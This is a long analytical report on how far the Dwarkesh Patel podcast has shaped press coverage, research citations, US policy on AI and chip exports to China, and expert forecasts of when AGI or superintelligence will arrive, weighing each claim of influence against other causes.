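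He noted that Nvidia's shares "didn't flinch", and explained this by the enormous demand for its chips. The steady price does rule out one possibility, that investors heard Huang's answers and decided in large numbers that the company was in serious trouble. It can't rule out much smaller effects, because share prices move every day for all sorts of reasons. Analysts who look for the effect of an event first subtract the movement they would have expected anyway:

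unexpected return = Nvidia's return − β × the market's return

Here β measures how strongly Nvidia's shares usually follow the market. If β is 1.5 and the market rises 1 per cent, an analyst expects Nvidia to rise 1.5 per cent, so a rise of only 0.5 per cent leaves an unexpected return of −1 per cent. Suppose the unexpected return typically varies by 2 percentage points from day to day (its standard deviation) and the company is worth $4 trillion. An analyst would need an unexpected move of about 3.9 per cent, or nearly $160 billion, to rule out chance with the usual 95 per cent confidence. If an interview reduced the company's value by $40 billion, the analyst could not distinguish the fall from ordinary daily variation.

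The share price is an even worse guide to what listeners believe about AI. An investor who came to expect AGI sooner might buy Nvidia's shares because labs would need more chips, while one who became convinced of a race with China might sell them, expecting Washington to tighten export rules. Their trades would cancel out even though both had changed their minds. Investors also already knew Huang's position on China, so they had little reason to trade on hearing it again.

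Zvi Mowshowitz, who disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares, went through the interview point by point on 16 April in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. He thought Huang contradicted himself on several points, for example by claiming both that China had all the computing power it needed and that Nvidia's sales there mattered a great deal to America. Mowshowitz argued that even people who don't expect superintelligence have reason to oppose the sales, because while chips are scarce, every chip that goes to China is one that an American company can't have. He supported talks with China about AI, but asked how anyone would verify a promise not to use it for cyberattacks.

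Mowshowitz concluded more broadly that if good arguments against export controls exist, he hasn't heard them. Huang's performance is weak support for this, since a chief executive under pressure may not make the best case. Kantrowitz offered a better argument on Huang's behalf, that exporting American technology makes AI models around the world more likely to carry American values. Kantrowitz suspected that Huang couldn't say so openly for fear of how China would react.

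Neither man said the interview had changed his view of export controls. It did change one reader's opinion of Huang's character. The reader, who had hardly ever heard Huang speak before, commented on Mowshowitz's post that the exchange "definitely lowered my opinion of him".

### Patel as an authority

Bloomberg's story drew only on a guest, but other journalists have wanted Patel's own opinion. On 28 March 2025 he appeared on Hard Fork, the New York Times technology podcast hosted by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. In the introduction to the episode, *The Tech Behind Signalgate + Dwarkesh Patel's "Scaling Era"* (2025), one of the hosts promised that Patel would explain why he still believed AI would benefit everyone in the end. That question calls for a considered view of the technology, and Roose and Newton could have asked many researchers instead. The Economist had Patel on its podcast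 less than three weeks later.

Both appearances came while Patel was promoting *The Scaling Era*, and authors with new books appear on many podcasts. Cases where he wasn't promoting anything are better evidence. In September 2026, Latent Space devoted an episode to why he was wrong about computer use, without having him on as a guest. Mowshowitz also examined Patel's side of the argument with Huang. Patel had presented the case against selling chips to China as devil's advocacy, but Mowshowitz thought he mostly believed it, with some uncertainty, and praised him for pushing back.

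Patel himself is sometimes more modest about his expertise. In the first part of the interview, Huang told him that no shortage in the chip supply chain lasts more than two or three years. This matters for AI forecasts because a long shortage would slow the growth in computing power. Patel replied that guests sometimes tell him the opposite, and that he lacked the technical knowledge to judge who was right. According to Mowshowitz, nobody online was discussing that part of the interview.

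### What guests say elsewhere

A citation overstates the show's influence if the guest would have said the same thing anyway. Huang had been making most of his case for at least a year. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reported in May 2025 that he had called export controls "a failure". That July he told CNN that China already had "plenty of computing capacity", according to The Nightly's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears*. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid* describes a separate YouTube session in which he attacked the nuclear comparison. He also discussed China in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, another long 2026 interview for a technology audience.

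Huang's views on China returned to the news in late 2026, when Nvidia's board pushed him out. The Long Game's *The Question Jensen Huang Brings Back to Washington* (2026) recounts that he then got his job back at the president's request. By then, writers had many interviews to choose from. *Jensen Huang's defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair* (Carbonaro, 2026) quoted footage Bloomberg filmed in October, in which Huang again called for dialogue with China on AI safety. On 5 December, the columnist Maureen Dowd linked to the CNN interview from the previous year. Carpenter (2026) followed her link and reprinted Huang's comments on China from that interview in *Jensen Huang in 2025*.

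| What Huang told Patel in April 2026 | Where else he said it |
|---|---|
| China already has plenty of computing power | CNN, July 2025 |
| America benefits when developers abroad build on its technology | CNN, July 2025 |
| It makes no sense to compare AI chips with nuclear weapons | The YouTube session |
| The United States and China should talk about AI safety | Bloomberg, October 2026 |

The podcast can fairly be credited with two contributions, but not with Huang's general case for selling chips. Kantrowitz's argument about Nvidia depended on Huang's remark about how Anthropic trained Mythos, which Huang couldn't have made to CNN in 2025 because the model didn't exist yet. Kantrowitz's criticism of Huang's answers on China depended on Patel, who kept asking the same question after Huang had avoided it.

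The same problem arises with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Patel interviewed in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, relayed Christiano's warning that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Christiano had also given this warning in three lectures, all of which are on YouTube, but Mowshowitz chose to work from the interview. Its transcript may have helped, since he borrowed its section titles for his post.

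Mowshowitz had already broken down Patel's 2026 interview with Elon Musk in the same way. A simple count of articles about the show would therefore include at least three from one newsletter writer that year. He calls such episodes "self-recommending", meaning he hardly has to decide whether to cover them.

### Research papers

Thirteen searches of arXiv, the online archive where AI researchers post their papers, found one definite citation of the podcast. The search terms were "Dwarkesh Podcast", "Dwarkesh Patel" and "dwarkesh.com", along with phrases from Patel's essay on AGI and from his interviews with Karpathy, Sutskever, Zuckerberg and the AI researcher Richard Sutton. One citation is a minimum, because the search tool matched meaning rather than exact names and could easily have missed a paper that mentions the show only in its list of references. The searches also didn't cover journals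 of law, economics or public policy.

*ECHO*, a May 2026 paper about AI agents that work through a computer's command line, cites Patel's March 2023 interview with Sutskever. According to its title, the interview explains why predicting the next piece of text could take a model beyond human intelligence. The paper's agents learn a model of how their surroundings behave without extra training effort, so the citation presumably supports the idea that a system learns about the world by predicting what comes next. The researchers consulted the transcript more than three years after the interview, which shows that an old episode can still be useful. But Patel's contribution was to record Sutskever explaining his own idea.

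*ECHO* lists Patel as the author of the interview. Other researchers credit the guest, so a search for the host or the show can miss the citation. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), for example, quotes Sutskever's view that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and credits it to "Sutskever, 2025". Patel interviewed him in November 2025, so the quotation may come from the podcast, but the credit alone doesn't prove it.

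Whatever its source, the remark matters to the argument of *The Novelty Bottleneck*, which uses a guest's opinion more seriously than a quotation in an introduction would. The paper argues that the human effort needed to direct AI grows in proportion to the size of the task, so a task twice as big needs twice the effort. If models could learn as they worked, that effort might grow only with the logarithm of the task's size, so each doubling would add the same fixed amount. Sutskever thinks researchers can solve the problem of poor generalization, and the paper treats such a solution as the most likely way for its thesis to fail.

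Researchers also have practical reasons not to cite podcasts. *Software Engineering Podcasts* (2026) surveyed researchers about podcasts as sources, and 26 responses mentioned the difficulty of finding or referencing material, while 15 mentioned a lack of credibility. Patel's transcripts largely remove the first difficulty for his show, but they do less about credibility because reviewers may still prefer a published paper to a conversation.

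Guests who explain their own research on the podcast have usually published it already. A listener who builds on that research should cite the paper, so the references won't show that she first heard the idea on the podcast.

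## What the record shows about policymakers

In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, highly recommended Patel's interview with Andrej Karpathy and drew attention to part of its discussion of education. This is the clearest sign that an American official values the show. The sponsor page mentions no officials and has no figure for listeners in government.

Krishnan was an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the government, so he came from an audience Patel already reached and may have been listening for years. If most of the show's followers in Washington are like him, it has a following there because its listeners took government jobs, and career officials might hardly know the show.

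Web searches and a check of several official documents found no speech, letter or report in which an official credited the podcast with a policy. The searches didn't cover every hearing transcript, and they couldn't cover private memos or conversations. Officials have little reason to say publicly which podcast gave them an idea, so the lack of public credit is weaker evidence against influence than it would be for journalists, who usually name their sources.

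### Karpathy and the White House

Fortune reported on 21 October 2025 that Karpathy had said on the show that AGI was at least a decade away and that many companies were exaggerating what their AI agents could do. His forecast was convenient for anyone in government who wanted to leave the industry alone, because he was a respected researcher and a distant AGI made regulation look less urgent. Axios (2025) had already described the approach of Congress and the Trump administration as "light-touch" in February.

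David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto, was the person most likely to use Karpathy's interview, but he had taken his position before it. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) described a widely discussed post on X in which Sacks argued against the "doomers". That was on 11 August, two months before the interview. A web search found no instance of Sacks citing Karpathy. If he did, he was using a famous name to support a case he had already made. Sacks has also co-hosted his own podcast, *All-In*, so he had plenty of other people to hear about AI from.

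Krishnan recommended the interview but singled out education. The conversation runs more than two hours, so recommending it doesn't mean he accepts Karpathy's date for AGI.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted for. They wanted the government to offer multi-year contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give the industry's supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others in the queue.

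The recommendation gives no date for AGI. A member of Congress could support it whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2045, so it is very weak evidence of the commissioners' timelines.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had written about a government AGI project five months earlier, in an essay published the same month as his interview with Patel. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy report on how such a project might work, says that people in Silicon Valley's AI scene had discussed the idea for years and credits the essay with bringing it into the mainstream. The passage doesn't mention the interview. Ivanka Trump reposted the essay on X, so it could reach the president's circle without the podcast.

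The Commission's recommendation has no endnote, so it cites neither the essay nor the interview. It comes from the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which has 626 endnotes. The 437 checked include every note to the section on AI, and none names Aschenbrenner or Patel. The 189 unchecked notes belong to later parts of the chapter, on subjects such as quantum technology and biotechnology.

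The Commission's staff cited podcasts as sources. One endnote cites an episode about Huawei and the chip war from *Manifold*, a podcast co-hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. Another cites a Wall Street Journal podcast about household robots. If the staff had taken facts about AI from one of Patel's interviews, they would probably have cited it too.

But the AGI proposal doesn't seem to have come from the staff's research. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a critical article published on the same day as the report, points out that the report mentions AGI only where it recommends racing to build it. The chapter discusses chips, cloud computing, data and existing models at length, and finds that China is having "mixed success". Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios that he had "put this idea on the table" with his colleagues. An idea that a commissioner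 proposes needs no endnote, and Kuiken could have come across it in an essay, on a podcast or in conversation. So although the endnotes are good evidence of what the staff used, they reveal little about what he had read or heard.

Kuiken explained his reasons to Axios without mentioning Aschenbrenner or Patel. He said that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that the United States had to get there first. He also thought Americans should assume that China could surprise them at any time, and shouldn't rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Axios published an edited excerpt, in which the interviewer didn't ask where he had got the idea.

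| Possible source of the proposal | Date | Known link to the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Talk in Silicon Valley | For years beforehand | Commissioner Jacob Helberg advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company |
| The Commission's hearing on emerging technologies | 1 February 2024 | The chapter draws on it |
| Aschenbrenner's essay | June 2024 | None in the endnotes checked |
| Aschenbrenner's interview with Patel | June 2024 | None in the endnotes checked |
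| Briefings, some of them classified | Before the report | The Commission says it used them |

The report was current to 11 October 2024, so the hearing, the essay and the interview all came early enough to have influenced it. The hearing took place four months before the other two. If a witness there proposed a national AGI programme, the commissioners could have got the idea without Aschenbrenner.

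It would be even harder to separate the interview's influence from the essay's. A commissioner who repeated one of Aschenbrenner's arguments could have found it in either. Only a remark that Aschenbrenner made to Patel and left out of the essay would suggest that the commissioner had drawn on the podcast.

Helberg went further than the report when he said that "China is racing towards AGI", as quoted by Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters. Obsolete found no evidence for this in the report and criticised the Commission's grasp of the subject. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and defines AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the sharpest minds at every task. Obsolete also wrongly said that the whole report has 344 endnotes, when this chapter alone has 626.

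Gwern, the pseudonymous writer whose praise Patel once quoted, responded to Obsolete's article by citing a later episode of *Manifold*. Hsu had been talking to investors, researchers and officials in China, and by Gwern's account he reported that the country had no Manhattan Project for AI and no interest in an arms race. The Commission's staff had used *Manifold* as a source on Nvidia's software. They could take a fact from the podcast without sharing Hsu's view of China, just as Michael Burry took facts from Patel's interview with Nadella.

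By February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised many Americans with a powerful model, which gave the commissioners a new argument. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" as the government considered tighter export controls. The Washington Times (2025) reported in May that Kuiken thought the Chinese were "doing better than we think they are". A congressional aide who became convinced of the race that spring could have been persuaded by DeepSeek's model, whether or not she had heard Aschenbrenner.

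### Senators and the Huang interview

In April 2026 Patel argued with Jensen Huang over whether Nvidia should sell advanced chips to China, a subject that senators were already investigating. In March the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren had written to the Commerce Department about chips that smugglers had allegedly diverted to China. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, quotes Huang telling reporters in May 2025 that "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." The senators contrasted this with a criminal indictment and a Financial Times estimate that China had obtained at least $1 billion worth of advanced AI processors in three months.

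The letter came too early to cite the podcast, but it shows that senators look for Huang's public remarks and quote them when they are useful. They had another good opportunity in June, when Warren asked him to testify before the Banking Committee. In her letter, quoted by Quartz (2026), she said she wanted to hear "NVIDIA's views on U.S. export control laws and regulations" and about its business in China, both of which Huang had discussed with Patel seven weeks earlier. The passages Quartz quotes don't mention the interview, and a web search found no member of Congress who had cited it.

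Huang turned Warren down and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead of testifying under oath, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. Patel had questioned him at length, so an aide preparing for the hearing had good reason to read the transcript, but no need to mention it in a letter.

The empty search should therefore lower one's estimate of the interview's use only a little. Suppose someone starts out 40 per cent confident that Senate aides used it. Suppose also that aides who used it would cite it publicly half the time, and that a web search would find half of those citations. The search would then come up empty in 75 per cent of the cases in which aides had used the interview, and in every case in which they hadn't. After an empty search, the probability that they used it is

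(0.4 × 0.75) ÷ (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.33.

With these invented inputs, the estimate falls only from 40 to 33 per cent. A thorough search of hearing transcripts and committee letters that found no citations would justify a larger drop, because it would be less likely to miss any.

Even a direct quotation wouldn't show that the interview had changed a senator's mind. Banks and Warren were pressing for stricter enforcement before Patel interviewed Huang. They would probably have quoted the interview to use Huang's words against him, as they did with his remarks to reporters. Patel would then have helped them make their case, much as he helped Alex Kantrowitz.

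### JD Vance and AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI develops into superintelligence before the end of the decade. Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander promoted it on Patel's show that month. Vice President JD Vance was later reported to have read the scenario.

Vance may not have found the scenario through the podcast, though these facts, put in that order, suggest he did. More than a million people read the scenario in its first few weeks. If 500,000 people watched Patel's interview and a fifth of them went on to read it, those 100,000 people would be at most 10 per cent of its readers. That share isn't the chance that Vance found it through Patel, because vice presidents don't find their reading the way other people do. An aide or a friend in the technology industry could have sent him the link.

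Another podcast has at least as good a claim. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo on 15 May 2025 for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Six days later his podcast released *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), in which Douthat and the vice president, speaking in Rome, discussed AI among other topics. Douthat therefore spoke to the scenario's main author and its most powerful reported reader within about a week, while Patel is connected only to the author.

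This doesn't prove that Vance heard of *AI 2027* from Douthat. He may have read it weeks before they met, since it is free online and he didn't need either podcast to find it. Crediting Patel would require an account from Vance or an aide of how the document reached him. Even if it reached him through Patel's show, Patel would have helped to distribute an argument that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had made in full elsewhere. Vance could also have read the whole document and rejected the date in its title.

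### Politicians as guests

Dominic Cummings, a former chief adviser to British prime minister Boris Johnson, appeared on the podcast in November 2023. Tony Blair, prime minister from 1997 to 2007, followed in June 2024. Neither held office at the time, but both wanted to influence people who did. Blair runs an institute that advises governments, and Cummings has long wanted to bring more scientists and engineers into the British state. Patel's podcast could introduce them to many people who build technology and are unlikely to follow party politics.

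The politicians' appearances are good evidence that they wanted to reach the podcast's audience. But they provide little evidence that it shapes policy, because politicians mostly use such interviews to present their own ideas to listeners.

The podcast may also have influenced Blair. His staff might have listened to old episodes to prepare him, or Patel might have made a point that stayed with him. Comparing the institute's papers from before and after June 2024 could show whether any new argument matched something Patel had said. The institute would be a better place to look than Cummings's writing because it works directly with serving governments.

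Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher, held a government post between his two appearances on the show. Patel first interviewed him in October 2023. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and had left by the time of his second interview in November 2026. He had helped to develop the standard method of training AI models on human feedback and was one of the best-known researchers in his field, so the government didn't need the podcast to find him. He gave his 2026 warning about superintelligence as a private researcher, although his time in government may have made listeners take it more seriously.

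Sarah Paine has a more direct connection to people in public service because she taught strategy to military officers. An officer who uses her ideas may well have learned them in her classroom.

No British, European or Chinese official is known to cite the podcast, though the search outside the United States was much less thorough. Senior Europeans have heard forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, raised the prospect of AI approaching human reasoning in a speech to the European Union's annual budget conference in 2025. But the heads of several frontier labs had been making similar predictions in public for months, so her advisers didn't need Patel to hear them. In China, where a podcast app has reposted his show notes, an official could easily follow the show without leaving any trace in English.

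### Patel's own proposals

Patel has also advocated policies himself, and in December 2026 he argued for wide access to frontier models. Labs can instead limit their strongest models to a few selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This can give defenders time to repair their software before attackers get the same tools, but it also leaves a small number of companies and officials with abilities that nobody else has.

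Patel's position fits badly with the Commission's plan. A government racing to acquire AGI before China would have strong reasons to guard its best models, and might also want to keep them from most Americans. Patel had already questioned the idea of a race with one winner when he interviewed Dario Amodei. If officials take their views from him rather than his guests, some of them might become less attached to that idea.

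No lawmaker was known to have responded by 5 December, less than a week after Patel made his case for wide access. Bills and hearings take months, so it is too early to judge whether his argument has influenced lawmakers.

If Congress votes for wide access in 2027, that won't by itself show that Patel persuaded anyone, because companies that build products on the labs' models also want access to the best ones and can hire lobbyists to ask for it. A committee memo that cited Patel, or a question at a hearing that used one of his examples, would be much better evidence. The most convincing evidence would be a member who publicly supported tighter limits before December 2026, then changed sides and gave Patel's argument as the reason.

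## Whether the show changed beliefs about timelines and the race

Many people in AI changed their timelines between 2024 and the end of 2026, and some of the biggest changes came within days of a widely discussed interview on Patel's show. To attribute a change to an interview, a researcher needs to know when the interview came out, what the same people believed shortly before and after it, and whether anything else could have changed their minds in those weeks.

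Measuring a group's beliefs once before an interview and once after isn't enough to isolate the interview's effect. Suppose the group's median date for AGI has been moving two months earlier every month, then moves three months earlier in the month of the interview. Only the extra month of change needs a new explanation, but a researcher with just two measurements would attribute all three to the interview.

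A further problem with public forecasts is that newcomers can move the median in either direction without anybody changing their mind. The Decoder reported that on Metaculus, a site where volunteers predict future events, the date for a fairly undemanding kind of AGI fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The number of forecasters had grown from about 20 to 747 since the question opened. A later copy of the page, with 1,700 forecasters, shows April 2028.

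### June 2024: an essay and an interview together

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and presented AI as an arms race with China. He released it on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024). Patel opened his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast by telling listeners that Aschenbrenner was releasing the series "today". If forecasts changed that month, the timing would not show whether the essay or the interview was responsible.

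The interview and the essay differ a little in content. The interview lasted about four and a half hours and, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, dwelt more on the consequences of AGI than on whether it would come soon. The argument for AGI by 2027 was mainly in the essay. An abstract from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, where Aschenbrenner spoke that September, summarizes that argument. Computing power for training was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms were adding another half. Together they made a full order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, each year and a factor of 10,000 over four years. Aschenbrenner also counted the gains from turning chatbots into agents, and expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

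If this calculation changed someone's estimate of when AGI will arrive, that person probably got the calculation from the essay or from someone who had read it. The interview is a more likely source of changed beliefs about the race, but the essay also covered the race, so a belief's subject isn't enough to tell which of the two changed it.

Most written responses addressed the essay rather than the podcast. Fortune credits the 165-page document with making Aschenbrenner known "seemingly overnight" outside AI safety circles, and Kannegieter's reply in Lawfare, a national security publication, disputes the essay's assumptions. This is some evidence that the essay did more than the podcast to reach outsiders. But critics usually respond to the written version of an argument, even if they found it through a podcast.

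A researcher could still look for people who encountered only the interview or only the essay. Forecasters on Metaculus sometimes explain in comments why they changed a prediction. Forecasters who linked to the interview but not the essay would be the most useful, though there may be very few.

Short timelines seem to have spread more widely months later. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, dates the spread to late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, its first models trained to reason at length before answering. People had been able to read or hear Aschenbrenner's case since June 2024. If that account is right, many people who weren't convinced by his argument alone changed their minds because of the new models.

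### October 2025: Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy's interview was released on 17 October 2025. Mowshowitz's commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, opens with a section titled "AGI Is Still a Decade Away". If the show influences its listeners' timelines, this interview should have moved some of them in the other direction, toward later dates for AGI.

Even a strong effect on listeners might be hard to see in a public forecast. At the start of 2025, the Metaculus date for a demanding version of AGI was July 2031, according to Longterm Wiki. If the typical forecaster still expected it in 2031 that October, and one in ten moved their date to 2035 after hearing Karpathy, the average date would move later by less than five months.

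Several other things could have caused a change of that size. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than three weeks before the interview, and Google released Gemini 3 a month after it. On 22 October a large group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Fortune had reported Karpathy's remarks the day before, so some people would have learned of his forecast without hearing the podcast.

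Some people had also become more cautious before Karpathy spoke. On 20 August the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the year's progress in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). He had seen fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. He found that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but with no very large jumps.

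In June, Patel had written in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) that some of his guests put AGI 20 years away and others two. He reported that spending over a hundred hours trying to make language models help with tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips "has extended my timelines". Anyone who had worked with the same models could have reached Karpathy's conclusion for the same reasons, months before hearing him.

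The natural place to look for a shift is the archive of daily predictions on Metaculus. A researcher should include only people who forecast both before and after 17 October, and compare the change in their forecasts with the usual drift over the summer. Surveys are less suitable unless they questioned the same people again within weeks. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a survey in which half the respondents expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90 per cent expected it by 2040. Most were early in their AI careers, so they would have made a good panel. Surveying them again in November 2025 would have shown how many had moved towards Karpathy's date, and asking which interviews they had heard could have separated his listeners from the rest.

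### November 2026: one cause for many forecasts

The autumn of 2026 has much better records, because several people published their forecasts along with reasons for changing them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 August | The AI Futures Project makes its timelines slightly shorter |
| 19 September | Nathan Lambert describes lab staff rapidly changing their expectations |
| 5 November | METR reports that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic |
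| 10 November | The AI Futures Project moves its forecasts much earlier |
| 13 November | Patel argues for superintelligence by 2030 |
| 16 November | Patel releases his interview with Paul Christiano |
| 20 November | METR reports rapid improvement in public models |

METR's November reports drew on two kinds of evidence. For the first, a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the team's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with AI assistance responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration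 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this included most of what the evaluators had found informative.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had been publishing dated forecasts all year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means that a lab would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The update listed four reasons: METR's revised measurements, results from new models, a faster estimated trend and the impressive performance of Claude Opus 4.6. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small change.

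The November change was far larger. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a 50 per cent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slowed down. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

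They translated METR's estimate into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8, since AI accounted for 80 per cent of a doubling. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had given under a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. Such a surprising measurement could change a forecast a great deal even if the podcast had no influence.

Patel published his essay three days after this update, so the essay can't have caused it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He cited METR's report and the labs' own figures, including Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. He also gave great weight to AI's recent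 progress in mathematics, where a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

The same advances therefore changed forecasters' predictions and gave Patel his subject. If someone surveyed his listeners on 1 November and again on 30 November, their predicted dates would almost certainly have moved earlier, but the same would very probably be true of AI engineers who had never heard of him.

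Others also influenced the show. Patel thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), for working with him on significant parts of the essay. Patel also wrote that he had been debating the question "both on and off the podcast". He may be the clearest case of someone whose timeline changed partly because of his guests, though he gave plenty of other reasons.

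The change in mood had begun well before November. In *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion), Lambert (2026) was already trying to make sense of how quickly so many people at OpenAI and Anthropic were revising their expectations. Lambert, a self-described moderate, thought San Francisco's competitive culture amplified any worry about AI. Eight days later, an introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) described belief in a "fast takeoff" as widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Patel had discussed the subject on the show that August and September, so his episodes could have contributed to the mood, but working alongside thousands of AI agents over the summer could have contributed too.

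By 9 November, four days before Patel's essay appeared, Mowshowitz (2026) had written in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's report had "updated many towards shorter timelines". On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, invertedpassion (2026) also wrote in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that the report had "spooked" AI insiders, though that post came after the essay.

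Even METR may get too much of the credit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that people were belatedly correcting their failure to take the labs' earlier statements seriously. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) supports him. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, the public and the best general forecasters had underestimated it even more, and only the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. People whose beliefs lagged so far behind the evidence might have changed their minds after almost any persuasive reminder.

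To isolate the essay's effect, a survey would have had to question people on 12 November and again before the Christiano interview appeared on the 16th. Many of them would still have been reading the AI Futures update in those four days. On 19 November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in Defense One that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the next year, and that AI's acceleration of research could create a runaway loop. The next day, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

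### People who were not persuaded

Some well-informed people resisted or reversed the move towards shorter timelines. Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but on 22 November, nine days after Patel's essay, he wrote in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that he had grown less comfortable with that position. He argued that METR had measured progress towards automating AI research, which doesn't show that an automated researcher would soon produce experts in every other field. He also suspected that Anthropic's acceleration was partly due to its larger supply of computing power for experiments.

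Ramez Naam, who had argued against an intelligence explosion in September, still didn't expect one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared the length of tasks AI handled inside the labs with estimates extrapolated from METR's tests. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's. METR's update also gave doubters some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

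Patel also heard from unconvinced readers. Cindy Wu objected on X that choosing a measure of progress that an AI can't game is "most of the game of making AGI". Patel answered that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. They discussed the essay's central argument in detail, but nothing in the exchange suggests that Wu changed her mind.

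These objectors show that even people who follow AI closely can encounter the argument without shortening their timelines. We can't tell from them how the average listener reacted, because people who disagree with an essay have more reason to write about it than people who accept it.

### Which way would the show have pushed?

Anyone who thinks the podcast spread short timelines also has to explain what happened to the listeners who heard long ones.

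| When | Who | On timelines | On China |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | AGI by 2027 | A race with the United States |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander | The *AI 2027* scenario | About 12 minutes on the race |
| June 2025 | Patel's essay | Longer than many of his guests' | None |
| October 2025 | Karpathy | AGI a decade away | None in the forecast |
| October 2025 | Patel and Romeo Dean, in an article | Considers short and long timelines | China does better if AGI is slow to arrive |
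| November 2026 | Patel's essay | Superintelligence by 2030 | None in the forecast |
| November 2026 | Christiano | A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | China could steal it, so labs should pause |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil | Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027; Erdil's median for full automation is 2040 | Stop antagonizing China if a treaty is needed |

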